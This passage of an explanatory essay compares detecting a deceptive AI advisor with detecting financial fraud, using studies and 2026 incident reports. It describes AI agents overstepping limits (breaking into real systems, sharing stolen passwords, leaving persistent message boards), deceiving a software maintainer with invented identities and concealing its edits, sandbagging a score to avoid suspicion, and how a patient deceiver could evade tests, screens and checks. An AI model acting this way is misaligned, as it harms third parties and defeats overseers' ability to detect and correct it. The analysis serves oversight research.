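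Each copy had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. A similar trend appeared, on average, across 14 programming tests in which the grader and the users differed only in the style of code they preferred.

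A supervisor who saw only the late copy that kept its promise 91% of the time would have had good reason to trust it. The trustees are in the same position, since they see how their advisor behaves under one set of incentives and have to guess how it would behave under another.

A model that tries to please the grader is not necessarily being strategically patient, because it would have a reason to wait only if it sought approval as a means to another aim. Højmark and colleagues' method does not show whether a model seeks approval for that reason or for its own sake.

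### Telling a test from a real decision

A deceptive advisor that mistook a test for a real £500 million decision would expose itself. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed tests of abilities they think a model needs for *scheming*, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that its developers did not intend. One is situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it. Testing for these abilities is useful because a model without them could not scheme successfully, whatever its aims.

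Some models recognise tests. When Højmark and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that its grader and its users wanted different things, the model treated the conflict as a test and did what the users wanted. This is one reason the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead.

Other researchers try to make their tests hard to distinguish from ordinary work. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini models programming tasks in the company's own safety-research software. Each task was a honeypot, a realistic opportunity for a model with hidden aims to pursue them. The models seldom showed signs of suspecting a test. They sometimes schemed when the instructions gave them a hidden goal or encouraged them to act more independently, but not otherwise.

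Results were less reassuring in simulated settings. In *Gram* (2026), Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. In many of these cases, the models seemed to be role-playing excessively or pursuing the assigned goal too zealously.

*AutoHoney* placed honeypots in four working software projects and gave models goals through instructions or planted documents. Whether a model had a goal affected scheming more than which goal it had, and even "promote mechanical pencils" led to substantial scheming. Models usually schemed less when they recognised a test, though some still schemed. A model that holds back only when it recognises a test will look safer in testing than it is.

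### Four break-ins by Claude

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). By September, the company regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based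 on what the model had said.

Two experiments had changed its view. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's steps clearly stated this. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then expressed more doubt but behaved much as before, abandoning its original plan only when they added an explicit statement that the system was live.

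Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

Anthropic attributed Mythos 5's actions to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal them and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, one result suggests that the model may not have been entirely frank. When researchers asked whether its actions could cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers, and in 27% when they told it that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

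This is nearly the opposite of how a patient deceiver would behave. A deceptive advisor that mistook the real £500 million decision for a test would give the trustees good advice and miss its chance to exploit their trust.

### Deceiving a real person

A separate incident did involve sustained deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

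Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the worst incident, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. According to Semafor, it also lied that the code was an innocent mistake. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

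The institute had asked the agent to solve a hacking challenge, deliberately given it internet access, and switched off the developer's safety filters, but nobody had told it to deceive the maintainer. This is the closest of the cases reported in 2026 to winning someone's trust in order to exploit it. The invented supporters resemble the extras con men hired to fill a fake brokerage. In the published accounts, though, the agent relied on pressure and false identities and did not first earn the maintainer's confidence with months of useful work.

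OpenAI researchers said in the summer of 2026 that agents involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been using an internal system as a message board for weeks. The agents shared passwords and divided up work there, and they made another board after OpenAI deleted the first.

In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had also left about 17,000 posts on a German website for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. In a statement quoted by Calcalist, the company said its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities".

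*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone or hid what it had done. The catalogue collects known cases, so it can't show how often agents do this.

### How long an AI keeps to an aim

The break-ins show that current models can pursue an aim for many hours. Anthropic's runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions in its run. This persistence seems to have come partly from momentum. In reruns, researchers inserted a reminder that only named systems were part of the exercise. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% if the reminder had come three turns earlier.

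Mythos 5's view of the situation was less stable. A long run exceeds a model's working memory, so the software periodically summarizes what has happened so far. Before the second summary, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged, when researchers asked, that it might be causing real harm. Immediately afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. A deceptive advisor with a similar weakness might lose track of its plan.

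OpenAI's agents worked around their memory limits by leaving messages for one another. Some agents in the British test left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. Both methods can let an aim outlast a single session, although people had set the original tasks in both cases.

Maintaining a lie takes a different skill from staying on a task. Vaugrante and colleagues told several models to deceive a user consistently, then changed the subject and returned to the first question. Llama 3.3 70B lied in 98% or more of its first answers but in fewer than 9% of its follow-up answers. OpenAI's o1 lied in 91% of its follow-up answers when the instruction came from the operator, and about three-quarters of those lies were consistent with the original one. Newer models are probably better at maintaining a lie. An advisor that answered honestly until the betrayal would need this skill much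 less, because it would have no earlier lies to remember.

### Giving up a small gain

Evidence of patience itself is the scarcest. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests in which a Claude Mythos model got the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score to avoid discovery, so it could weigh an immediate gain against a later risk. But it was hiding that it had already taken the answers in the same task, rather than behaving well to gain a larger opportunity later.

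In the Confidence Game, a model traded fees against its reputation, but on the researchers' instructions and over only two rounds. The commission experiment could be a better test because the advisor has a reputation score and several months to use it. In the example with the $3,500 product, the fourth of six months has begun and there is a 40% chance that the client will ask for a second opinion. The advisor can expect this much from each recommendation:

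worst product: 60% × $3,500 = $2,100

municipal bonds: 60% × $120 = $72

Honest advice this month would therefore cost the advisor $2,028. Suppose it will recommend the worst product in both remaining months, for the same commissions. Honesty now would then earn it more only if it reduced the chance of a second opinion in those months from 40% to below about 11%. An advisor that cared only about commissions would probably deceive the client immediately. Merrill and Srivastava label each month's recommendation separately, so their figures do not show whether any model was honest early in order to deceive later. Researchers could test this by raising the last month's commission and checking whether the models became more honest in the earlier months.

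Opportunism explains the incidents of 2026 better than patience does. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and they used forbidden methods as they found them. The agent that invented identities planned several steps ahead, but it did so to reach a goal in the exercise it was already doing.

### The comparison with talking apes

Some researchers think studies of scheming have claimed too much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, compares these studies to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without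 realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that implies beliefs and desires. One example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

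Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a menacing scenario can make ordinary confusion look like scheming. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down may waver between the two orders. It might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, but nobody would consider that dangerous. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

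Two months later, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported "behaviors consistent with scheming" in controlled tests of several companies' models. That wording allows for more innocent explanations. Research from 2026 answers more of the criticisms. Højmark and colleagues used a proper control, comparing copies of a model that differed only in what they had learned about the grader. Krakovna and colleagues replaced contrived stories with real programming work. The British institute reported how many runs went wrong out of the total, and its worst case involved a real person whom nobody had told the agent to deceive.

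Better methods have not always produced more alarming results. Gemini did not scheme unprompted in the most realistic setting, and the planted goals in *AutoHoney* fit the sceptics' view that models often scheme because they have been given a goal. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 also supports the warning against inferring a model's beliefs from its words, although the mistake there had made the model look better than it was.

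Experts still disagree about what the incidents mean. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming, replied in effect that agents from several developers keep using methods that nobody authorised, and that the developers cannot stop this despite enormous financial incentives to do so. Both points seem right. People supplied the goals, as Mitchell says, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI systems have hidden aims of their own, though they give good reason to think that a system with such an aim might use deception to pursue it.

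### Why finding no patient deceiver is weak evidence

No published search has found an AI system that, without being prompted, built up trust in order to betray it. The largest search was Anthropic's. After finding the fourth break-in, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other incidents as serious as those four. But the search was designed to find break-ins, so it would not have flagged an advisor that was building trust through a thousand sound recommendations about bonds and currencies.

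As with a clean track record, the value of a search that finds no deception depends on how likely it was to catch a deceiver. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is deceptive. If the search would catch 99% of impatient deceivers, finding nothing cuts the chance that the model is one of them to about 0.01%. If it would catch only 20% of patient deceivers, because the rest would recognise the tests or ignore bait that was too small, the chance falls only to 0.8%. These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured how well any search would detect a patient deceiver.

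The lack of known cases is some evidence that hidden aims are not widespread in today's models, because if they were, researchers would probably have caught a few models that deceived clumsily by now. The misbehaving agents they have caught were mostly pursuing assigned tasks. This record is weaker evidence about more capable models.

Deception may also become harder to find. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour in its new model, Astra.

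The public record is incomplete. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth break-in. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' publicly visible posts on the German website only after outsiders had published a report on them.

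## Which warning signs of fraud carry over

Financial regulators publish lists of warning signs so that investors can avoid a fraud without proving that it is one. The pension trustees could check their advisor against such a list. The SEC's *Protect Your Money*, a staff guide from March 2026, warns that some scammers try to "build trust slowly over time", and tells readers not to invest with someone just because of an impressive track record. But its main advice about such scammers is to distrust anyone who makes contact uninvited, which doesn't apply here because the trustees chose their advisor themselves.

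Five of the signs in the table are common ones from the SEC's *Ponzi Scheme* page, and the sixth, pressure to act fast, is from the SEC alert *10 Red Flags That an Unregistered Offering May Be a Scam*. The last two columns are inferences, because the regulators were writing about human swindlers.

| Warning sign | What it can reveal in a fraud | Counterpart in an AI advisor | Would an honest AI show it? |
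|---|---|---|---|
| High, steady returns | Invented profits | Almost no errors, even where luck plays a part | Yes, if its tasks are easy |
| Secret or complex methods | A strategy that doesn't exist | Reasoning that nobody can follow | Nearly always |
| No registration or licence | A seller avoiding scrutiny | An unknown developer, or a model replaced without notice | Sometimes |
| Errors in paperwork | Statements with no real trades behind them | Reports that don't match the bank's records | Yes, by mistake |
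| Trouble withdrawing money | Money that has gone | Results that nobody else can check | Yes, on long-term questions |
| Pressure to act fast | A seller who fears a check | Advice to skip an independent valuation | Sometimes, when prices are moving |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, warns investors about trading bots that supposedly win 100% of the time. The trustees' advisor has been right 1,000 times out of 1,000. A perfect record is more suspicious when the task involves more luck. Nobody makes money on every trade, but a competent program should pick the cheapest broker's quote every time. The trustees should look harder at the advisor's advice on when to buy dollars, since even an honest advisor would sometimes be unlucky. Their bank statements rule out invented purchases, so a perfect score on timing would probably mean somebody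 had used a lenient standard of success.

Secrecy is nearly useless as a sign of fraud, because users can seldom follow how any AI system reaches a recommendation. The SEC alert describes a more useful form of it, vagueness about who is involved in a deal or where the money is going. The trustees can ask who borrows from the loan company and what property secures the loans without understanding the model, though a capable deceiver would have good answers ready.

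Registration is weak evidence of an advisor's aims. The SEC says that most Ponzi schemes involve unlicensed people or unregistered firms, but *Finding Bernie Madoff* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2011) found that registered advisers committed slightly over half of the investment frauds in its data and accounted for most of the money involved. A registered firm can therefore easily run a large fraud, but registration isn't a bad sign in itself, because registered firms probably also manage most of the money.

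Sloppy documents have become a weaker clue. The North American Securities Administrators Association, a body of state and provincial regulators, notes in *Sorry, Your Adviser May Be a Fake* that scammers now use AI to produce professional websites without the old typing errors. The association thinks the other warning signs generally remain the same. Errors in an AI advisor's report could easily be honest mistakes, since language models sometimes invent facts.

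Reluctance to let money out carries over more closely. The SEC's *Ponzi Schemes Targeting Seniors* advises investors to be suspicious if someone presses them to roll over an investment instead of cashing it in. An AI advisor might likewise find a reason to wait whenever the trustees proposed selling some of their private shares to test the price. Selling early can be a bad idea, so one such objection means little, but the trustees should worry if the advisor objects to every test they suggest.

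Urgency is a useful warning sign because it can appear when the advisor gives the deceptive advice, before any money has moved. The SEC says that any reputable promoter will give investors time to do research. An honest AI might also say that a bond must be sold today, but the trustees can check whether the deadline is real by asking someone other than the advisor. A deceptive advisor with 1,000 good results may already be trusted enough that it doesn't need to hurry anyone.

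The regulators' lists work better if the trustees apply them to the loan company instead of the advisor. The company is private, has no market price and could not quickly return the fund's money. The SEC points out that many private offerings are legitimate, so these facts don't prove fraud, but they would be reasons for caution no matter who recommended the company.

### Screening funds by their returns

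Researchers have turned some of these signs into statistical tests. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) looks for unusual patterns in hedge funds' reported returns. *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (Luce, 2010) describes an earlier version of the work, which covered 8,770 funds between 1994 and 2008. Of these, 195 were "problem" funds that had faced SEC enforcement or investor lawsuits.

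The tests, or flags, look for patterns common in invented or doctored figures. One flags a fund if the chance of it having so few losses was less than 10%. Others look for returns that repeat too often, or for last digits that don't occur in natural proportions. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) adds a flag for returns that bear no relation to any known trading strategy. Madoff's invented returns had this feature, but so would the real returns of a manager with an original strategy.

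Luce reports that 51% of funds with reporting violations had returns that looked random, compared with 23% of funds with a clean legal record. Combining the flags into one score separated the two groups better. According to Bilney's (2013) summary of the paper, almost half of the funds with violations scored higher than 90% of the clean funds. A regulator who set the cut-off at that level would catch about half of the known offenders and flag 10% of the clean funds.

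The true performance could be better or worse. Some of the "clean" funds may be frauds that nobody has caught, as Bollen told Vanderbilt. But strange returns may themselves prompt investors to sue, in which case the flags would partly predict which frauds people notice. Regulators do use such screens. The SEC (2011) announced enforcement actions against three firms and six people under a programme that looks for abnormal performance.

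One flag shows how easily an innocent pattern can look like cheating. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, found that hedge funds reported far more small gains than small losses, as though managers were nudging slight losses above zero. Jorion and Schwarz, in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, pointed out that performance fees have the same effect. Suppose a fund keeps 20% of any gain and charges nothing on a loss. A gain of 1% becomes 0.8% after the fee, while a loss of 1% stays as it is. The fee squeezes gains into a narrower range, so if returns before fees are evenly spread around zero, the density of results just above zero rises by a quarter:

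1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Jorion and Schwarz found no such jump in funds without performance fees, but one appeared when the researchers subtracted hypothetical fees from the returns. In returns before fees, funds that trade mainly in shares had no jump, while funds with harder-to-sell assets still had a smaller one. *Discontinuities in Returns* (2021) used regulatory data to separate changes in the value of a fund's assets from the income those assets paid. The jump came entirely from the income, which managers don't control.

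But Bollen and Pool had also found that the jump disappeared in the three months before an audit. It is less clear why fees or income would stop having their effect just then, so some managers may have been cheating after all.

### Screening advisers before a fraud begins

Unusual returns can reveal a fraud only after it has started. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, tried to predict fraud from what firms had to tell the SEC, including past legal violations, conflicts of interest and how closely anyone monitored them. The 2011 version covers 13,853 firms that filed between 2001 and 2006, and SEC cases up to 2010. An investor who avoided the 5% of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29% of all frauds, 27.4% of frauds involving theft, and over 40% of the money lost.

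Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) tested the method on frauds discovered since the original paper, and it still had significant predictive power. It predicted fraud by rogue employees better than fraud by whole firms.

These results are good for a screen that uses only public filings, but 71% of the frauds were at firms outside the riskiest 5%. Most firms in that 5% were probably honest. If 1% of all firms were fraudulent, about 6% of the riskiest group would be. An investor with thousands of firms to choose from loses little by avoiding that group, but a fund that has built its work around one AI advisor would find it much harder to switch.

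### What a screen for AI advice would need

To build a similar screen for AI advice, researchers would need a record of each recommendation, the sum at stake, who stood to gain, whether the advisor could expect its advice to be checked, and the outcome. They could then look for several patterns.

An advisor's errors might consistently favour one party. Dimmock and Gerken describe an investment firm, K.W. Brown & Company, that bought securities, waited to see how they did, then kept the profitable trades for itself and assigned the losing ones to its clients' accounts. No single trade would have looked odd, and the fraud was visible only in who received the profits.

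Suppose an AI advisor has made 20 mistakes in choosing between two brokers, and 16 of those mistakes favoured the same broker. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either broker, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time. But someone who checked 100 pairs of brokers should expect to find about one such split by luck. An honest advisor could also be biased, perhaps because its training data contained more praise for one of the brokers. And the trustees' own advisor has made no mistakes, so they can't use this test.

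Accuracy might also fall as the stakes rise. If an advisor is wrong on 2% of small decisions and on 3 of its 20 large ones, the difference is unlikely to be luck, since an error rate of 2% would produce three or more mistakes in 20 only about 0.7% of the time. But large decisions tend to be harder, so an honest advisor could easily have the same results. A fairer test would be to ask the advisor the same question several times with different sums at stake.

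*Do hedge funds manage their reported returns?* (Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, 2009) looked for inflated returns in December, when hedge fund managers have the most to gain from them because performance fees usually depend on the year's results. Among funds with strong incentives and good opportunities to inflate returns, December returns were 0.34 to 0.70 percentage points higher than in other months, after adjusting for risk. Extra effort in December does not seem to fully explain the gap, which was smaller in funds with less to gain and persisted when the researchers allowed for effort. The researchers knew to compare December with other months because they knew what managers wanted, but nobody would know which decisions to compare for an AI advisor with a hidden aim.

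The pattern before audits also suggests testing whether advice gets worse when the advisor thinks nobody will check it. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often in answers it believed the operators would not read, which hints that a model's beliefs about who will read an answer may affect what it says. Researchers would have to vary what the advisor believed about checking while keeping the questions the same, but a model that recognised the experiment could behave well throughout.

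A set of known cases would be the hardest thing to obtain. Bollen and Pool could compare 195 problem funds with thousands of others. Nobody has a similar set of AI advisors that built up trust and then betrayed it, so nobody can measure how often a warning sign appears in them. Researchers could train models to deceive and study those instead, but a screen that caught them might miss a model whose aims had developed in another way. A million copies of one model would not help much, because they would count as roughly one case.

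### Why most flagged advisors would be honest

Even a good sign produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose that 1% of advisors are deceptive, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and in 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 advisors, 100 are deceptive and 80 of them show the sign. But 495 of the 9,900 honest advisors show it too. By Bayes' theorem:

chance that a flagged advisor is deceptive = 80 ÷ (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

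About 86% of flagged advisors would therefore be honest. An advisor without the sign would still have a 0.2% chance of being deceptive.

The table makes the same calculation for the screens on hedge funds, assuming for illustration that 1% of funds are fraudulent.

| Sign | Share of frauds that show it | Share of others that show it | Chance of fraud after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented sign above | 80% | 5% | 14% |
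| A high combined score | about 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Returns that look random | 51% | 23% | 2% |
| A sign that everyone shows | 100% | 100% | 1% |

False alarms on this scale do happen. Dimmock and Gerken looked at 126 investment advisers that another research team had classed as having problems, based partly on violations by affiliated companies. Only six had an incident of fraud.

Two signs together can be much stronger evidence of deception than one. If a second sign were as strong as the first and independent of it, an advisor that showed both would have a 72% chance of being deceptive. But signs often share a harmless cause. An advisor that handles fast-moving markets may press for quick decisions and leave little time for outside checks, so the second sign would add little evidence.

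Repeating a test also adds false alarms. If the trustees ran the same test every month, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, 71% of honest advisors would set it off at least once in two years. People who have dismissed several harmless alarms may not take the next one seriously.

With £500 million at stake, a 14% chance of deception would justify an expensive check, though not an accusation. The expected loss from deception is £70 million, up from £5 million when the chance was 1%.

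### Signs in the record and signs in the situation

All of this assumes that deceptive advisors show the sign more often than honest ones. If an advisor behaves honestly until its betrayal, its earlier advice shows nothing unusual. A test of past advice that flags 5% of honest advisors will also flag about 5% of these deceptive ones, so the chance that an advisor is deceptive stays at 1% after a flag.

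A deceptive advisor that knows the test might do even better. Bilney notes that hedge fund managers may change their methods once researchers publish the flags, though many of the flags are likely to remain relevant because they reflect managers' incentives. The SEC's warning signs are on the public web, so a language model has very likely read them. If deceptive advisors avoided a sign so carefully that only 2% of them showed it, compared with 5% of honest ones, seeing the sign would lower the chance that an advisor was deceptive to 0.4%.

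The trustees would do better to look for features of the arrangement that make a betrayal more rewarding or harder to catch. Dimmock and Gerken's predictions could work before a fraud began because they relied partly on information about such features, including conflicts of interest and monitoring. Deason and colleagues found that Ponzi schemes were more common in US states where people were more trusting, which also suggests that opportunity matters.

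The clearest warning sign that carries over to an AI advisor is a request for more authority. A deceptive advisor would ask in order to control larger sums, but an honest one may ask for access to the fund's bank account because it needs it to match payments to invoices. The trustees can ask whether the task requires that access and whether a narrower permission would be enough. If the advisor could finish the job by reading the account but keeps asking for the power to make transfers, the trustees have more reason to worry.

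Requests for fewer checks are just as ambiguous. After 1,000 correct answers, an honest advisor could reasonably point out that a second review costs money and has never found an error, but a deceptive one could make the same argument. It would help to know whether the advisor ever recommends more checking, particularly on large decisions whose results won't be known for years.

Sole reliance means the user has no other source of advice on a question. The SEC tells investors to be cautious if only the salesperson seems to be involved in a deal, or if someone asks them to keep it secret. An AI advisor might suggest ending a consultant's contract or keeping the loan company's plans from outside valuers. But the consultant may be poor value, and funds often have to keep a large purchase confidential so the price doesn't rise before they buy.

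In many cases the advisor would not have to ask for anything. The trustees relaxed their checks unprompted, as they would have with an honest advisor. A deceptive advisor could even refuse extra authority for a while to seem modest. A request from the advisor is therefore some evidence about its aims, but a change the trustees made on their own shows only how much a betrayal could harm them.

The loan decision has some of these features, such as its size and the years that will pass before anyone can check the result. The trustees can see these features before they invest, without having to decide whether their advisor is honest.

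## Which safeguards against fraud carry over

Banks and pension funds protect themselves from dishonest staff without knowing in advance who is dishonest. Some of their safeguards limit how much one person can take, or rely on facts from someone that person doesn't control. These should work about as well against an AI advisor, whatever its goals. Other safeguards are weaker against software because they depend on people fearing prison, making mistakes or having colleagues who notice things.

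| Safeguard | How it works on people | How well it carries over to an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Custody by a third party | A bank holds the money, so the advisor can't take it | Well, but the trustees can still send the money away themselves |
| Approval limits | One person's decision can lose only so much | Well, if the limit covers linked decisions |
| Separation of duties | A thief needs accomplices | Well between different systems, badly between copies of one model |
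| Outside confirmation | Someone independent vouches for the facts | Well for facts, poorly for forecasts |
| Surprise examinations | The suspect has no time to prepare | Only if something is already wrong |
| Compulsory leave | A substitute finds what the absent person was hiding | Only if something is already hidden |
| Rotation of auditors | A new auditor has no past mistakes to protect | Well for the people who review the advice |
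| Whistleblowing | Colleagues notice and report | Poorly for the AI, better for the people around it |

### Limiting what the advisor can reach

Madoff could invent his customers' profits because his own firm held their money and wrote their statements. American rules try to prevent this. According to GAO's *Investment Advisers* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, advisers with access to clients' money must keep it with a bank, broker or similar *custodian*. They must also have good reason to believe that the custodian sends statements directly to the clients. Stealing the money then usually requires people at both firms to conspire.

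The evidence for custody rules is mixed. Dimmock and Gerken found more fraud among firms that had custody of clients' assets, but the difference was not statistically significant after they controlled for the firms' other features. Using an in-house broker did predict fraud. K.W. Brown, for instance, could assign its losing trades to clients only because its own brokerage handled them. Firms with custody already had to accept unannounced audits, which may have made custody look safer than it is.

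Custody carries over to AI almost unchanged. If the bank takes payment orders only from the trustees, the advisor can't steal the fund's money. The bank's statements must also go directly to the trustees, because an AI that summarised them could invent profits as Madoff did. But custody would not stop the betrayal in the pension fund's case, because the trustees would order the £500 million payment themselves. The bank would check that the order was genuine, but not whether the loan company was sound.

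An approval limit does restrict that loss. The broadest evidence on fraud by insiders comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' analysis of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Losses also rose with length of service, from $50,000 in the first year to $200,000 after more than ten years. This may be because employers trust long-serving staff too much, but such staff also tend to hold senior jobs.

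The trustees could invest no more than £50 million in anything they cannot value without the advisor. That would cut their maximum loss on the loan company by 90% and, with a 1% chance of betrayal, their expected loss from £5 million to £500,000. It would protect them equally well from an honest mistake. The limit has to apply to the combined total of linked investments, or the advisor could get around it by recommending ten companies with the same owner. It also shouldn't rise automatically with the advisor's record, since the prospect of larger sums gives a deceptive advisor a reason to wait.

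Paying the £500 million in ten yearly instalments would help less than it seems to, because the fund would already have paid in £350 million by the time the first large loans fall due, after seven years.

People also make exceptions to limits. In 19% of the ACFE cases, the main weakness was that somebody had overridden an existing control. Trustees might well override a limit for an advisor that had been right 1,000 times, so somebody who has not worked with the advisor should have to approve any exception.

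Separation of duties means one person chooses an investment, another pays for it and a third keeps the accounts, so a thief needs accomplices. It doesn't stop people who are willing to collude. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person acting alone. Those figures leave out thefts that were prevented because the would-be thief couldn't find a partner.

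A fund could divide the work between AI systems in the same way, but the safeguard might be weaker if the systems were copies of one model. An employee who proposes a theft to a colleague risks exposure, while copies with the same hidden aim might cooperate without exchanging a message, because each could predict what the other would do. The system that recommends an investment and the one that checks the accounts should therefore come from different developers, and a person should make the payment.

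### Confirming facts with outsiders

Auditors check a company's bank balance by asking the bank. The PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms, explains in its *Statement in Support of Adoption of New AS 2310* that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than a company's own records. But the auditor has to be sure that the reply comes from the outsider.

Russell Wasendorf, the head of the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, defeated such checks for nearly 20 years. He opened a post office box, where he received letters that regulators thought they were sending to his bank, and sent back forged replies. According to Fox Business' *Peregrine Financial Group ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years in jail*, prosecutors argued that he stole more than $215 million using little more than the box, Photoshop and inkjet printers.

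The fraud ended in 2012, soon after the futures industry's regulator pressed him to allow electronic confirmation, in which a service checks that the person replying has the authority to do so. *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (Bloxham, 2012) reports that the founder of the company selling the service believed this ended the fraud, though the founder had an obvious interest in saying so. The check was cheap, at $23 to $115 for all of a client's accounts at one bank on a given date. The PCAOB has since updated its 30-year-old standard to reflect electronic methods, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

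An AI advisor could forge documents more easily than Wasendorf did, and the agent in the British test had already invented several people online. The trustees should therefore find the outsider's contact details themselves and should not let the advisor send the questions or receive the answers.

Before investing, they could use this method on the loan company by picking 30 of its loans at random, asking the borrowers whether they owe the money, and looking up who has a legal claim on each property. If a tenth of the loans were fictitious, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. But confirmation shows only that the loans exist, so a deceptive advisor could choose a company whose borrowers are real but unlikely to repay.

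### Waiting for the deceiver to slip

The ACFE compared frauds at organisations that had a given safeguard with frauds at organisations that did not.

| Safeguard | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or compulsory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
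| External audit of accounts | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 15 months |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

These differences may not be due to the safeguards, because organisations that hold surprise audits probably take other precautions too. Size alone probably doesn't explain the differences. Small organisations are much less likely to hold surprise audits, but their median loss was close to that of the largest ones. Every organisation in the data also suffered a fraud, so the figures don't cover frauds that a safeguard prevented altogether.

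A surprise examination gives a thief no time to borrow money to fill a gap or to forge the missing papers. When the GAO studied the custody rule, about 1,300 American investment advisers had to undergo a surprise examination each year, and 12 of them reported paying between $3,500 and $31,000. In about three years, examiners found around 100 advisers in serious breach of the rule, though a breach is not necessarily a fraud. The accountant relies on the adviser for the list of accounts to check, however, so a thief can leave a victim's account off it. Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that some "surprise" examinations took place at the same time every year.

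A surprise examination during the advisor's first 1,000 recommendations would find nothing wrong, because the AI would not yet have betrayed the trustees. The threat of an examination may not deter the AI either, since it can't go to prison, though it might still care about failing. If the trustees checked half of its large recommendations at random, and each check had a 90% chance of catching a betrayal, a betrayal would succeed only 55% of the time. But the AI might wait for a decision that nobody would check. The trustees make so few large decisions that they should check them all.

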